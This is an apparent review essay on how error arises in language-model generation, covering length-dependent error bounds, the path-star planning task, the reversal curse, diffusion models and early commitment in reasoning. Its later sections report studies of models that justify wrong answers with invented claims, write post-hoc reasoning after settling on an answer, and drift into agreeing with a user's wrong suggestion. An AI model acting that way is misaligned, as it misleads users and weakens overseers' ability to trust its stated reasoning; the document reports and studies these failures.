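Theorists study how far a trained model's distribution over whole answers is from the true distribution, and whether that gap must grow with answer length. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that this growth depends on whether the model class contains the true distribution. The model class is the set of all distributions that a given kind of model can produce with some setting of its weights. If the true distribution isn't in that set, the class is misspecified. For example, a model that reads only the last ten tokens can't reproduce text in which every bracket closes correctly, however well it is trained, because some brackets opened more than ten tokens earlier.

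Their measure of error is the squared Hellinger distance between the true distribution $P$ and the model's distribution $Q$ over complete answers:

$$D^2(P,Q) = \sum_y \left(\sqrt{P(y)} - \sqrt{Q(y)}\right)^2$$

The error is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they share no answers. If the only right answer is 408 and a model writes it 81 per cent of the time, the error is $(1-0.9)^2 + 0.19 = 0.2$.

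Suppose first that the class contains the true distribution. Rohatgi and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Dylan Foster and colleagues for next-token training with the usual logarithmic loss. With $n$ training sequences and $|\Pi|$ candidate models, the trained model satisfies

$$D^2 \leq \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The length of the sequences doesn't appear. A longer document gives a model more opportunities for error, but it also gives it more tokens to learn from, and the model uses the same weights at every position. This model writes from left to right and reads its own output, and its error still need not grow with length. The result applies to answers as long as the training sequences, so it promises nothing about much longer ones.

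The guarantee fails when the model class is misspecified. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which some model in the class has an error of at most $\varepsilon^2$, but next-token training picks one with an error of order $\varepsilon^2 H$, where $H$ is the length. More data does not help, because training chooses the wrong model.

In a simple example from Jiang and colleagues, nearly all sequences are $H$ fair coin flips, written as ones and zeros, but one in $H$ begins with a rare prompt followed only by ones. The model has one adjustable number, $\theta$, between 0 and 1. At $\theta = 0$ it treats every token as a fair coin flip, which is correct for the common sequences but wrong for the rare ones. Raising $\theta$ makes ones much more likely after the rare prompt, but also slightly more likely everywhere else.

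The rare prompt appears so seldom that getting it completely wrong adds at most $2/H$ to the squared Hellinger error. The logarithmic loss gives it much more weight because it adds a penalty for each of the $H$ tokens in a rare sequence. For long sequences, moving from $\theta = 0$ to $\theta = 1$ reduces loss by an average of 0.38 on the rare ones and increases it by about 0.12 on the common ones. Training therefore leads to $\theta = 1$, which makes the model's predictions worse on the common sequences.

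| Length H | Error at θ = 0 | Error at θ = 1, chosen by training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.063 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.062 | about 310 |

Here the model's error relative to the best available model grows in proportion to the answer's length, even though the model has unlimited data and finds the exact minimum of its loss. Each token depends only on the prompt, so an early error cannot affect a later one, and errors do not compound in LeCun's sense.

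A better training method could, in principle, keep errors from compounding. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, with unlimited computation, a learner can keep its error within a constant multiple of the best model's, whatever the answer's length. The method compares candidate models by the probabilities they give to whole sequences, which is impractical for large classes of models. They also prove that if the training objective sums a separate loss for each token, this multiple must grow in proportion to the length $H$ in the worst case.

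In November 2026 Jiang and colleagues found an intermediate result for a class of models in which tokens are binary and each prediction depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. Their algorithm runs in reasonable time and keeps the factor to about $\sqrt{H}$, or 100 at a length of 10,000, by giving less weight to exceptional sequences. They also proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm that must return a model from the class can do substantially better for models with arbitrarily many features. Language models are far more complex than this class, so developers can't infer from this result what factor to expect in practice.

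### Generation, objective, model class or computation?

In these theorems, misspecification makes it possible for error to grow with length, and the training objective causes the growth. In the coin-flip example, training the same network with a different objective would give $\theta = 0$ without changing the left-to-right generation, so the growth is a training-induced error. The error that remains at $\theta = 0$ comes from the limits of the model class. Computation matters because it limits how good an objective developers can use.

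Self-conditioning is a generation error by the definition used here, since editing the model's earlier replies changes how often it makes mistakes. But training may contribute just as much. Next-token training rewards continuing a text in the same vein, and during generation that text includes the model's earlier mistakes. If reinforcement learning explains why the Qwen3 reasoning models were immune, then training can remove the tendency without changing the order in which a model writes.

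None of these studies measured how misspecified a real language model is, so we can't use the theory to estimate how much of the decline in the running-sum task comes from the choice of objective. The decline began even when the history contained no errors, which suggests that models have difficulty with long contexts before any error compounds. A model can also fail without a long context or an earlier mistake if its first token commits it to a path it has not planned.

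## Which errors come from writing in one direction?

A model that writes from left to right sometimes has to choose the start of an answer before it has worked out the end. In small experiments, such models choose no better than chance, even on problems that are easy to solve backwards. Left-to-right models also often fail when a question reverses a fact they have learned. Different training can reduce or remove both failures in models that still write from left to right, so the errors come mainly from training rather than from the order of writing. The order of writing has a clearer effect on how many examples a model needs before it learns to plan ahead.

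### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a minimal problem that requires looking ahead. A path-star graph has several arms that spread out from one starting point. This one has three arms:

- 12 → 5 → 31 → 8
- 12 → 40 → 17 → 23
- 12 → 9 → 26 → 2

The prompt lists the nine connections in random order, followed by the start (12) and the goal (23). The model must write the path between them: 12, 40, 17, 23.

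The problem is easy to solve backwards. Only one connection leads to 23, and it comes from 17. Only one leads to 17, and it comes from 40, which connects to the start, 12. A model that writes forwards has to trace this path back before it writes 40, because the three connections leaving 12 don't indicate which arm ends at 23. After 40, it only has to follow the single connection leaving each number, first to 17 and then to 23.

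Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each number from the correct path so far. It can therefore learn to predict 17 and 23 by finding the connection that leaves the previous number and copying the number at the other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned this shortcut, it learns almost nothing more from 17 and 23, although they could have helped it learn to trace the path backwards.

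That leaves only the first step, 40, to teach the model to plan. Tracing the path back takes several lookups in a row, and a mistake in any of them leads to an arbitrary number, so a model that gets most of them right does no better than one that gets none. If there were ten possible operations for each of four lookups, the model would have to find the one combination in 10,000 that works. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the search time grows exponentially with the path's length. The proof does not cover a model biased toward repeating one operation at every step, which would have only ten possibilities to try.

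The researchers trained three models on 200,000 graphs each: a small transformer, the larger pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent network. On new graphs of the same shape, all three did about as well as random guessing among the arms. When the researchers supplied the first step of a randomly chosen arm, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. Given the correct first step, the small transformer nearly always finished paths of up to 40 numbers. Compounding errors, the subject of the previous section, therefore contributed almost nothing to the failure.

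Two controls showed that the models could do better. In one, the models learned to write the path from the goal back to the start. In the other, called teacherless training, a row of identical dummy tokens replaced the correct path in the input, so the models had to predict the whole path from the graph alone and could not use the shortcut. The table shows how often GPT-2 Large wrote the whole path correctly.

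| Arms | Numbers in the path | Ordinary training | Reversed path | Teacherless training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

Teacherless training either worked almost perfectly or failed completely. In most of the failures, the model could not fit its training examples, probably because the task is very hard to learn without a shortcut. The small transformer learned only the easiest graph this way, and Mamba learned none. Where the method worked, GPT-2 Large learned the end of the path before the beginning, which suggests it found the backward solution by itself.

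Bachmann and Nagarajan use these results to separate two kinds of failure. In the first, a model has learned a good plan but makes a mistake while carrying it out, and a program that checks its work and backtracks could correct the mistake. In the second, which occurs on the path-star task, the model has never learned to plan, so its probabilities for the first step are wrong. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no such program could fix this second failure. Their conclusion is too strong for a graph with three arms, where a program could try each arm until one reached the goal. But the program would then be doing the search that the model failed to learn, which would become impractical in a problem with many choices.

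The two controls don't fully isolate the cause. The first changes the order in which the model writes, and the second stops it from reading its own output. They show that the networks can represent a solution, but not that a model writing from start to goal could learn one.

### Can a left-to-right model learn to plan ahead?

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) repeated the experiment with a smaller transformer and two million training graphs. The model failed in all eleven runs for every number of arms, even when it had to predict only the first step. Bachmann and Nagarajan found the same with GPT-2 Large. The first step is therefore hard to learn even without the shortcut, and the shortcut removes the help that the rest of the path could have given.

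Frydenlund then found that much of the difficulty of the first step comes from how the prompt presents the graph. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the model learned the task.

| Order of connections | Position of start and goal | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | After the graph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuffled | Before the graph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
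| Each arm in order | After the graph | 100 | 36 | 9 | 9 |
| Each arm in order | Before the graph | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A model with causal attention can link an arm's connections as it reads them if they appear in order. If it already knows the goal, it can also recognise the right arm when it gets there. If the connections are shuffled, the model has to assemble each arm from pieces that may be out of order.

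Showing the model the same graph with different goals also helped when each arm was in order. With four arms and the goal after the graph, the share of successful runs rose from 9 to 91 per cent. Frydenlund also proved that a transformer can in principle solve the task, so the failure does not come from an architectural limit. However, these experiments used an easier prompt and did not get the left-to-right model to solve the original version.

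In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) solved several of the original graphs by changing the training text. Their method, Trelawney, copies a later part of the path and inserts it before the first step, between two special markers. In the example above, the training text might become 12, [17], 40, 17, 23. This splits one difficult prediction into two easy ones. The model only needs to find the number before the goal to predict the inserted 17, and then the number before 17 to predict 40.

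The researchers trained a model on a mixture of altered and ordinary examples, then let it generate its answer as usual, without inserting anything. The model solved every test graph with five-number paths and 2, 5 or 20 arms, whereas a model given ordinary next-token training solved 50, 20 and 5 per cent, respectively. The first model still wrote from start to goal, so changing the training data removed the error.

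Longer paths were harder. With two arms and ten-number paths, accuracy under ordinary generation stayed at chance (50 per cent) after training on inserted pieces of varying length and position. It rose to 91 per cent when the model first wrote its own intermediate goal. Training with varied insertions also helped on a more realistic task, following an algorithm that finds groups of mutually reachable points in a network. On problems of size 15, it raised accuracy under ordinary generation from 27 to 48 per cent.

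In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) found that left-to-right models can learn the task even from the original training text. Earlier experiments had scored the model only on its predictions of the path because, as Frydenlund explained, the graph's labels were random and therefore unpredictable. Trainin and colleagues also scored its predictions of the graph's text, and used up to 50 million different examples. Most of their left-to-right models then reached more than 95 per cent accuracy, while models trained on as many examples but scored only on the path failed to learn the task.

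The graph's labels are random numbers, but most appear in two connections, so a model can predict some of the text by keeping track of which connections are still incomplete. This may teach it to represent the arms before it has to choose one, which could explain why predicting the labels helps. Trainin and colleagues say the exact reason needs more study.

Only the set of scored tokens changed in this comparison, while the network, the number of examples and the direction of writing stayed the same. In most settings, the model went from failing to succeeding. The original path-star failure is therefore a training-induced error. Developers normally pretrain language models by scoring every token, so next-token training can be part of the remedy.

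It is less clear how often similar failures occur in ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a model trained on novels may learn to resolve a plot using the backstory already on the page, without learning that the author had to plan that backstory. Such a model would introduce arbitrary conflicts and then force a resolution. The two researchers have not tested this conjecture, and they did not test very large models on the path-star task.

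### Matched models that write in different orders

Even if a left-to-right model can learn to plan, a model that can write in any order may learn more easily. To test this, Trainin and colleagues built an autoregressive model with causal attention and a masked diffusion model with bidirectional attention, both based on the same 12-layer transformer. They trained each model on new graphs until it wrote the whole path correctly more than 95 per cent of the time on ten successive checks, or until it had trained on 50 million examples.

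The autoregressive and diffusion models could both learn the task, but the number of examples the autoregressive model needed grew much faster as the graphs got larger. Larger networks helped both models but did not close the gap. An autoregressive Mamba model learned more smoothly than the transformer but still needed many more examples than the diffusion model.

Three variants of the task showed where the gap came from.

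| Task | What the model must learn | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Write the path from start to goal | Depends on the order of writing | Diffusion needs far fewer |
| Write the path from goal to start | One backward lookup at a time | About equal |
| Write only the first step | The whole lookahead | About equal |
| Finish the path after the first step | One forward lookup at a time | About equal |

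When both models wrote backwards, the autoregressive model learned as quickly as the diffusion model. When both had to predict only the first step, the diffusion model lost its advantage because it could no longer use the rest of the path as working space. The two models also differ in their attention and training objective, but if either difference had been enough to produce the gap, the gap should have remained when the models had to solve the same kind of step.

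The diffusion model's order of writing explains its advantage. It starts with every position in the path masked, predicts them all, and keeps the prediction it is most confident about. In the three-armed example, there are three candidates for the number after 12 but only one, 17, for the number before 23. The model therefore fills in 17, which leaves only one candidate for the position before that. Trainin and colleagues recorded the order on 20,000 test graphs and found that the model worked back from the goal, although no one had specified that order.

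The diffusion model does not always work backwards, but seems to begin wherever the next step is most certain. In another test, Trainin and colleagues joined two stars so that both ends of the path had several choices, and included a point from the middle of the path in the prompt. The model started from that point and worked outwards in both directions. They conclude that it had found an order in which it didn't need to look ahead, rather than learning to do so. They leave open whether it would have any advantage on a problem with no easy place to start.

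The autoregressive model learned in two stages. Its accuracy first jumped at the same point in training as the diffusion model's, when both had apparently learned to follow single connections. After that jump, its only one, the diffusion model could solve the task. The autoregressive model's accuracy plateaued before jumping again, and its internal states came to encode each number's distance from the start much more clearly than the diffusion model's did. This fits the idea that the autoregressive model had to map the whole graph before it could choose an arm.

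So the model could still learn the task, but the direction of writing meant it needed more examples. In practice, the training text may not contain enough examples of a rare problem for the model to learn it.

### The reversal curse

In a 2024 paper, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which language models that have learned "A is B" often fail to name A when given B. A model trained on "Alice's child is Bob" might be able to name Alice's child but not Bob's parent. Strong models could often work out the answer when the prompt contained the original sentence, so the problem was retrieving the fact from the weights.

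Next-token training readily explains the reversal curse. "Alice's child is Bob" trains the model to predict Bob after Alice, but not Alice after Bob. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) prove that for a simple one-layer model and two-token sentences, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the trained direction as training continues, but stays at chance in the other.

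Masked training sometimes hides Alice instead, and the model must fill the gap in "___'s child is Bob". This teaches it to recover Alice from Bob, but with the gap before Bob. In the reverse question, "Bob's parent is ___", the gap comes after. Jeon and colleagues set out to explain why learning one should help with the other. In their one-layer model, a visible word $B$ at position $j$ adds the following amount to the score of answer $A$ at the masked position $i$:

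$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

Here $Y_{A,B}$ is the strength of the stored association from Bob to Alice, and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from the gap to Bob. Of the two, only the attention weight depends on where the gap and Bob are in the sentence. When training on the original sentence increases $Y_{A,B}$, the model can use the same association to answer the reverse question if the attention weight from the gap to Bob is large enough.

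This explanation predicts that the effect should depend on how the network represents position, and an experiment confirmed it. Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models, all with the same masked objective, on ten-token sequences in which a lower-case letter always came before its capital. They hid the lower-case letter and tested both orders.

| Method of representing position | Accuracy in the trained order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
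|---|---|---|
| Added to each token's own representation | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| RoPE, which rotates the vectors that determine attention | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| ALiBi, which adjusts attention by distance | 99.7% | 99.8% |

A one-layer autoregressive model scored 99.8 per cent in the trained order and zero in reverse. The first method in the table mixes position into the stored association, so what the model learns about a capital in one position transfers poorly to another. The other two use position only to direct attention. Masked training therefore makes the reverse answer easier to learn, but how much easier depends on the network design.

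The difference also appears in larger models. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and three autoregressive models on facts stated in one direction, then tested them in both directions. The table gives accuracy on T-REx, a collection of general facts, and on questions that ask for a child's parent after training on facts that go from parent to child.

| Model | Type | T-REx, trained direction | T-REx, reverse | Naming the parent, reverse |
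|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Masked diffusion | 92.3% | 81.5% | 48.3% |
| Dream 7B | Masked diffusion | 83.0% | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Autoregressive | 87.3% | 2.8% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Autoregressive | 89.8% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Autoregressive | 100.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

Qwen3.5 is trained to reason, but this did not help it here. Jeon and colleagues argue that written reasoning can help a model use a fact it has already recalled, but doesn't guarantee that the model can recall the fact from the reverse question. Dream's weaker result on T-REx may be because its developers started from an autoregressive model, though the experiment did not test this.

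The order of writing can hardly explain the errors, because the answer to "Who is Bob's parent?" may be a single name, and a one-word answer is the same in either direction. The useful remedies change the training. Jeon and colleagues list several that other researchers have tried, including training on reversed text, redesigning the dataset and adding examples based on the relation between the two names. For instance, a developer could add "Bob's parent is Alice" to the training data. The model would then learn the missing prediction and could still write from left to right.

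Someone still has to decide which facts are reversible. "Every poodle is a dog" doesn't mean every dog is a poodle, and a model that reverses associations too readily could make this mistake. Jeon and colleagues don't claim their mechanism teaches a model which reversals are valid. They also don't treat ALiBi's near-perfect score as a reason to recommend it for every model, because tasks in which order matters may need a different balance.

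### Training on several tokens at once

Trelawney makes a left-to-right model learn about later tokens by putting them into the text. Multi-token prediction changes the objective instead, training the model to predict several future tokens at once. Teacherless training is an extreme form in which the model predicts the entire answer at once. According to Thankaraj and colleagues, most methods of this kind either require substantial changes to the network or make learning much harder. GPT-2 Large's failures on the larger path-star graphs are an example of this difficulty in learning.

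Teacherless training can also help outside artificial graphs. When Bachmann and Nagarajan tried it on sums of two three-digit numbers, the model learned from fewer examples than under ordinary training, though writing the answer's digits in reverse order worked better still. Reversal suits addition because carries move from right to left. A developer who knows which parts of an answer depend on others can choose a suitable order, but in most text no single order suits every sentence.

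### What does a free order cost?

Filling in tokens in any order lets a model start with the easiest part. Models usually give up some of this freedom by filling in several positions per round, which can make a diffusion model faster than an autoregressive one. Trainin and colleagues tested how this affects accuracy, using their path-star model on graphs with two arms and 20-number paths. The model got more than 99 per cent of the numbers right when it filled in one or two per round, but only 76 per cent with four per round and 36 per cent with eight.

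The weights were the same in every run, so the extra mistakes are generation errors. A model that fills in four numbers at once cannot use the first to work out the second. This is especially damaging in the path-star task because each number depends on its neighbour.

Arithmetic has similar dependencies, and masked diffusion models have tended to do worse on it than autoregressive models. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (St Sauver, 2026) compared LLaDA 8B with Llama 3.1 8B, an autoregressive model of the same size. LLaDA solved 75.6 per cent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and Llama solved 82.0 per cent. On the programming problems in HumanEval, LLaDA scored 37.2 per cent and Llama 45.7 per cent. The models were trained on different data, so these gaps may not come from the order of generation.

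St Sauver suggests that a diffusion model struggles to coordinate distant parts of an answer while most of it is still masked. To test this, St Sauver gave both models a plan of about 100 tokens, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 without seeing the correct answer. On GSM8K, LLaDA's score rose to 87.2 per cent and Llama's to 87.7 per cent, which almost closed the gap. Plans with the wrong strategy lowered LLaDA's accuracy by 16.3 percentage points, while plans with altered numbers lowered it by only 1.1. Without a plan, doubling the number of rounds added 3.7 points.

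The plan came from a much stronger model, so it may have supplied reasoning as well as coordination. LLaDA did not improve when it wrote its own plan. Weaker models also have more room to improve. As a partial check on this, St Sauver compressed Llama until it scored 73.2 per cent without a plan, slightly below LLaDA. The plan then added 7.1 points, compared with 11.6 for LLaDA. This supports the coordination explanation, although the compressed model sometimes repeated itself, which may have reduced its gain.

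Diffusion models can also take longer to train. In *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Vicentino (2026) trained a small model of each kind on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories. A training step took about the same time for both, but the autoregressive model reached its best result after 14,000 steps, while the diffusion model was still improving at 20,000. The comparison used only one run of each model, and the diffusion model had about a third more parameters.

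The autoregressive model began 99.8 per cent of its stories with the same word, "Once", whereas 93.4 per cent of the diffusion model's stories had a unique five-word opening. The diffusion model's stories also contained more grammatical errors. Vicentino attributes the variety to the order of generation, since a model that starts with "Once upon a time" has already narrowed down what can follow. But the diffusion model also ran at a higher initial temperature and with a repetition penalty, which may explain some of the difference.

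### DiffusionGemma

In June 2026 Google released a larger diffusion model, DiffusionGemma, an experimental open model with 26 billion parameters. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, say it is up to four times faster than autoregressive generation on GPUs. NVIDIA reports more than 1,100 tokens per second on one H100 chip when serving few requests at once. But according to van Weelie (2026), in *Google releases DiffusionGemma 26B-A4B*, it scores a few points lower on benchmarks than the standard Gemma 4, the autoregressive model it is based on.

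DiffusionGemma starts with up to 256 random tokens and predicts a token for every position, according to *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026). It keeps the predictions it is confident about, replaces the others with new random tokens, and repeats until the text is complete. Because it uses random tokens instead of mask tokens, it is not a masked diffusion model.

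Trainin and colleagues compared DiffusionGemma and Dream with three autoregressive models, including Gemma 4, on established planning problems. The diffusion models did better on Sudoku and on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, and DiffusionGemma scored highest on both. It did much worse than the others at planning trips, largely because the scoring program could not read its answers. The models differ in their training as well as their order of generation, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the matched path-star experiment. The advantage also isn't universal, since LLaDA and Llama both scored 19.1 per cent on St Sauver's version of Countdown.

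DiffusionGemma also still writes partly in one direction. It writes long answers in blocks of 256 tokens and must finish each block before starting the next. Trainin and colleagues imitated this by dividing a ten-number path into two blocks. Their diffusion model filled in the first block forwards, because the end of the path was not yet available, and the second mostly backwards. Such a model can therefore plan freely within a paragraph or two, but may still commit too soon to the early parts of a long proof or story.

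## How do trained tendencies and early commitment combine in a chain of reasoning?

A model that writes from left to right can commit to a wrong answer in its first few words and then produce reasons for it. Training influences which answer comes first and whether the model defends or withdraws it. On questions where reasoning adds little, researchers can often read the answer from the model's internal state before the reasoning begins. In longer reasoning, the model can also move toward agreeing with the user as it writes. The written reasoning is poor evidence of whether the model committed early or shifted along the way, and some kinds of training make it less reliable.

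### Snowballing

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied models that state a wrong answer and then support it with false claims. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions, on whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" 96 per cent of the time and ChatGPT 98 per cent. GPT-4 answered 17 per cent correctly and ChatGPT 40 per cent.

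Wrong answers always came with a justification. GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, but when asked separately, it answered that 13 was not a factor of 9677. When the researchers asked each model about its own false claims in a new conversation, ChatGPT rejected 67 per cent of them and GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent, so a lack of knowledge could not explain most of the false claims.

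Zhang and colleagues predicted snowballing when two conditions are both met. The model gives its verdict before its reasons, as people often do and as instruction-tuned models have learned to do, and the question needs more steps than the network can carry out in one pass. Complexity theory suggests that testing whether a large enough number is prime, or searching a large enough flight network, needs too many steps, but the researchers did not show that the numbers and networks in their own questions were large enough.

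These conditions don't explain why GPT-4 did far worse than guessing. Only about 11 per cent of whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, so a model that cannot test a number in one pass would usually be right to say "No". GPT-4 may have learned that tendency in training, but every number in the first set was prime, and writing the verdict first left it with a wrong "No" to justify. A tendency to say "No" would also have inflated the recognition rate, because every factor that the researchers asked about was false.

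Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question moved the reasoning ahead of the verdict. The models' error rates were then zero on the senator questions, at most 10 per cent on primes and at most 30 per cent on flights. But 95 per cent of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained claims that it could recognise as false when they were presented separately. An early mistake in the reasoning could therefore have the same effect as starting with a wrong verdict.

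Both models are now obsolete, but in *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested three newer ones, including one that reasons before it answers. They collected 111 answers to obscure factual questions in which a model had stated a wrong fact and built further claims on it. They then replaced the first wrong fact and had the model continue from there. With the correct fact in place, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5 to 48.1 per cent.

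A different wrong fact worked just as well. When asked the question again on its own, the models answered correctly in only 2 of the 111 cases, so they were not repeating an error despite being able to give the right answer. This doesn't contradict the result from Zhang and colleagues, who tested claims that the models could check. The errors that disappeared were generation errors, since only the model's earlier output had changed. But Sadi and colleagues had chosen answers that already contained follow-on claims, so almost any change to the text might have reduced the errors.

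Later false claims can also be harder to detect than the first. Chakrabarti found that a model's uncertainty rises at the first unsupported claim but halves within one token, while its disagreement with a stronger model takes three to five tokens to halve. A standard detector, which samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning, gave a signal about 30 per cent weaker for later false claims than for first ones.

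### Answers fixed before the reasoning starts

In snowballing, the model has already written its wrong verdict or claim, but a model may also favour an answer before it has written anything. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models on four kinds of two-choice question. They trained simple classifiers to predict each model's final answer from its internal state at the last token before the reasoning. A classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over the five models.

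| Question | Accuracy gained from reasoning | Classifier's score before reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | −0.2 points | 1.00 |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | +1.2 points | 1.00 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | +9.4 points | 0.91 |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | +9.7 points | 0.75 |

The answer was easiest to predict on the tasks where reasoning helped least. On logical deduction, the models seem to have worked out much of the answer while writing out their reasoning.

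Cox and colleagues then steered the models towards the opposite answer by adding the classifier's direction to their internal states. This flipped answers more often than an equally large change in an unrelated direction did. Some steered models invented facts to support the new answer, and one called Lionel Messi a basketball player. Others stated only true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

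The steering continued at every token after the prompt, so it shows that this direction influences the answer, but not that the answer was already fixed when the reasoning began. Another test suggests that the answer could still change. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its correct answers about anachronisms, even though the classifiers had predicted those answers almost perfectly. These early answers are better described as strong leanings that later text can overturn.

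A hint in the prompt can create such a leaning. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and looked for cases where a model switched to the hinted option. A classifier given only the model's internal state before the reasoning began predicted these switches about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, detected them from the complete reasoning. The researchers excluded reasoning that mentioned the hint.

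Inserting an answer as the model's own earlier reply changed more of its answers than any other hint, including an expert's suggestion. This fits the idea that a model's own earlier statements influence it more than other people's do. However, only the prompt with the inserted reply asked the model to explain its reasoning, which may have led it to defend that reply.

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, found a similar failure with no hint. In the prompt, a user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 attempts. Its thinking mode barely helped, and it gave the wrong advice every time it had to fill in an answer template with a slot for the action. Jo had at first limited the model to 1,024 tokens, and thinking then seemed to reduce the error, but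 most of that apparent improvement came from attempts that ran out of tokens before answering.

Jo also used a second model, trained to answer questions about internal states. Just before Qwen3-8B committed to an answer, the second model's output was "walk" in 15 of 22 attempts (68 per cent), compared with 17 per cent of readings on unrelated prompts. The 15 included five of the six attempts that ended in "drive". The sample is small, but it suggests that Qwen3-8B leans towards walking from the start and that long reasoning occasionally overturns this. The tendency probably comes from training text in which people walk short distances, although Jo did not test this by varying the training.

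### Agreement that builds up during the reasoning

Other experiments locate the point in the reasoning that determines the answer. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, tested four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on school science questions. The user talked about the topic over several turns, often with a personal stake in it, before suggesting a wrong answer. Duszenko used only questions that the model usually answered correctly without this pressure.

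To find the sentences that led to agreement, Duszenko cut the reasoning off after each sentence and generated 20 new continuations from there, more than 200,000 in all. If $\text{acc}$ is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, the importance of sentence $s_k$ is

$$\text{Imp}(s_k) = \text{acc}(s_1,\ldots,s_{k-1}) - \text{acc}(s_1,\ldots,s_k)$$

If 16 of 20 continuations reach the right answer before a sentence and 4 of 20 do after it, the sentence's importance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Duszenko calls a sentence a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 0.5. One user, whose grandmother's village had been destroyed by a tsunami, suggested tidal waves as the answer to a question about the edges of tectonic plates. The correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, was more probable until the model's fifth sentence, which mentioned the village and made the user's answer more probable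 instead.

In the model that Duszenko examined most closely, 87 per cent of the sycophantic responses contained a strong anchor, a single sentence on which the answer heavily depended, usually 5 to 15 per cent of the way into the reasoning. Only 13 per cent of the correct responses depended as heavily on one sentence. "Anchor" may be too strong a word, though. Duszenko counted 1,462 sycophantic anchors in 509 responses, an average of almost three each, but only 101 of those responses ended in agreement with the user. Accuracy can fall by 50 percentage points at most twice before it has to recover, so either the models often returned to the correct answer after an anchor or some anchors were sampling noise.

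Written reasoning can also help a model resist a user's suggestion. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, all since replaced by newer ones, with and without reasoning. The table shows how often each model, when given a suggestion, gave up an answer it had got right without one.

| Model | User suggests, direct answer | User suggests, reasoning first | Professor suggests, direct answer | Professor suggests, reasoning first |
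|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 8% | 84% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 25% | 51% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 14% | 50% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% | 77% | 44% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% | 16% | 25% |

Reasoning reduced deference in five models and increased it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are net changes, since reasoning led models to keep some answers they would otherwise have given up and to give up others they would have kept.

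Feng and colleagues tracked the three open models' preference for each option as the models reasoned, and found that it often changed. When it moved towards the user's answer, the reasoning contained contradictions, arithmetic errors or invented facts that supported that answer. On questions of opinion, the models left out opposing considerations. The sycophantic reasoning was otherwise hard to recognise because its length, sentence structure and tone barely differed from those of ordinary reasoning.

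### Do the two patterns conflict?

Duszenko concludes that the prompt does not determine sycophancy, whereas Mirtaheri and Belkin could predict it from the prompt alone. Neither the type of model nor the subject matter can fully explain the difference, because both studies included models trained to reason and drew questions from the same science benchmark.

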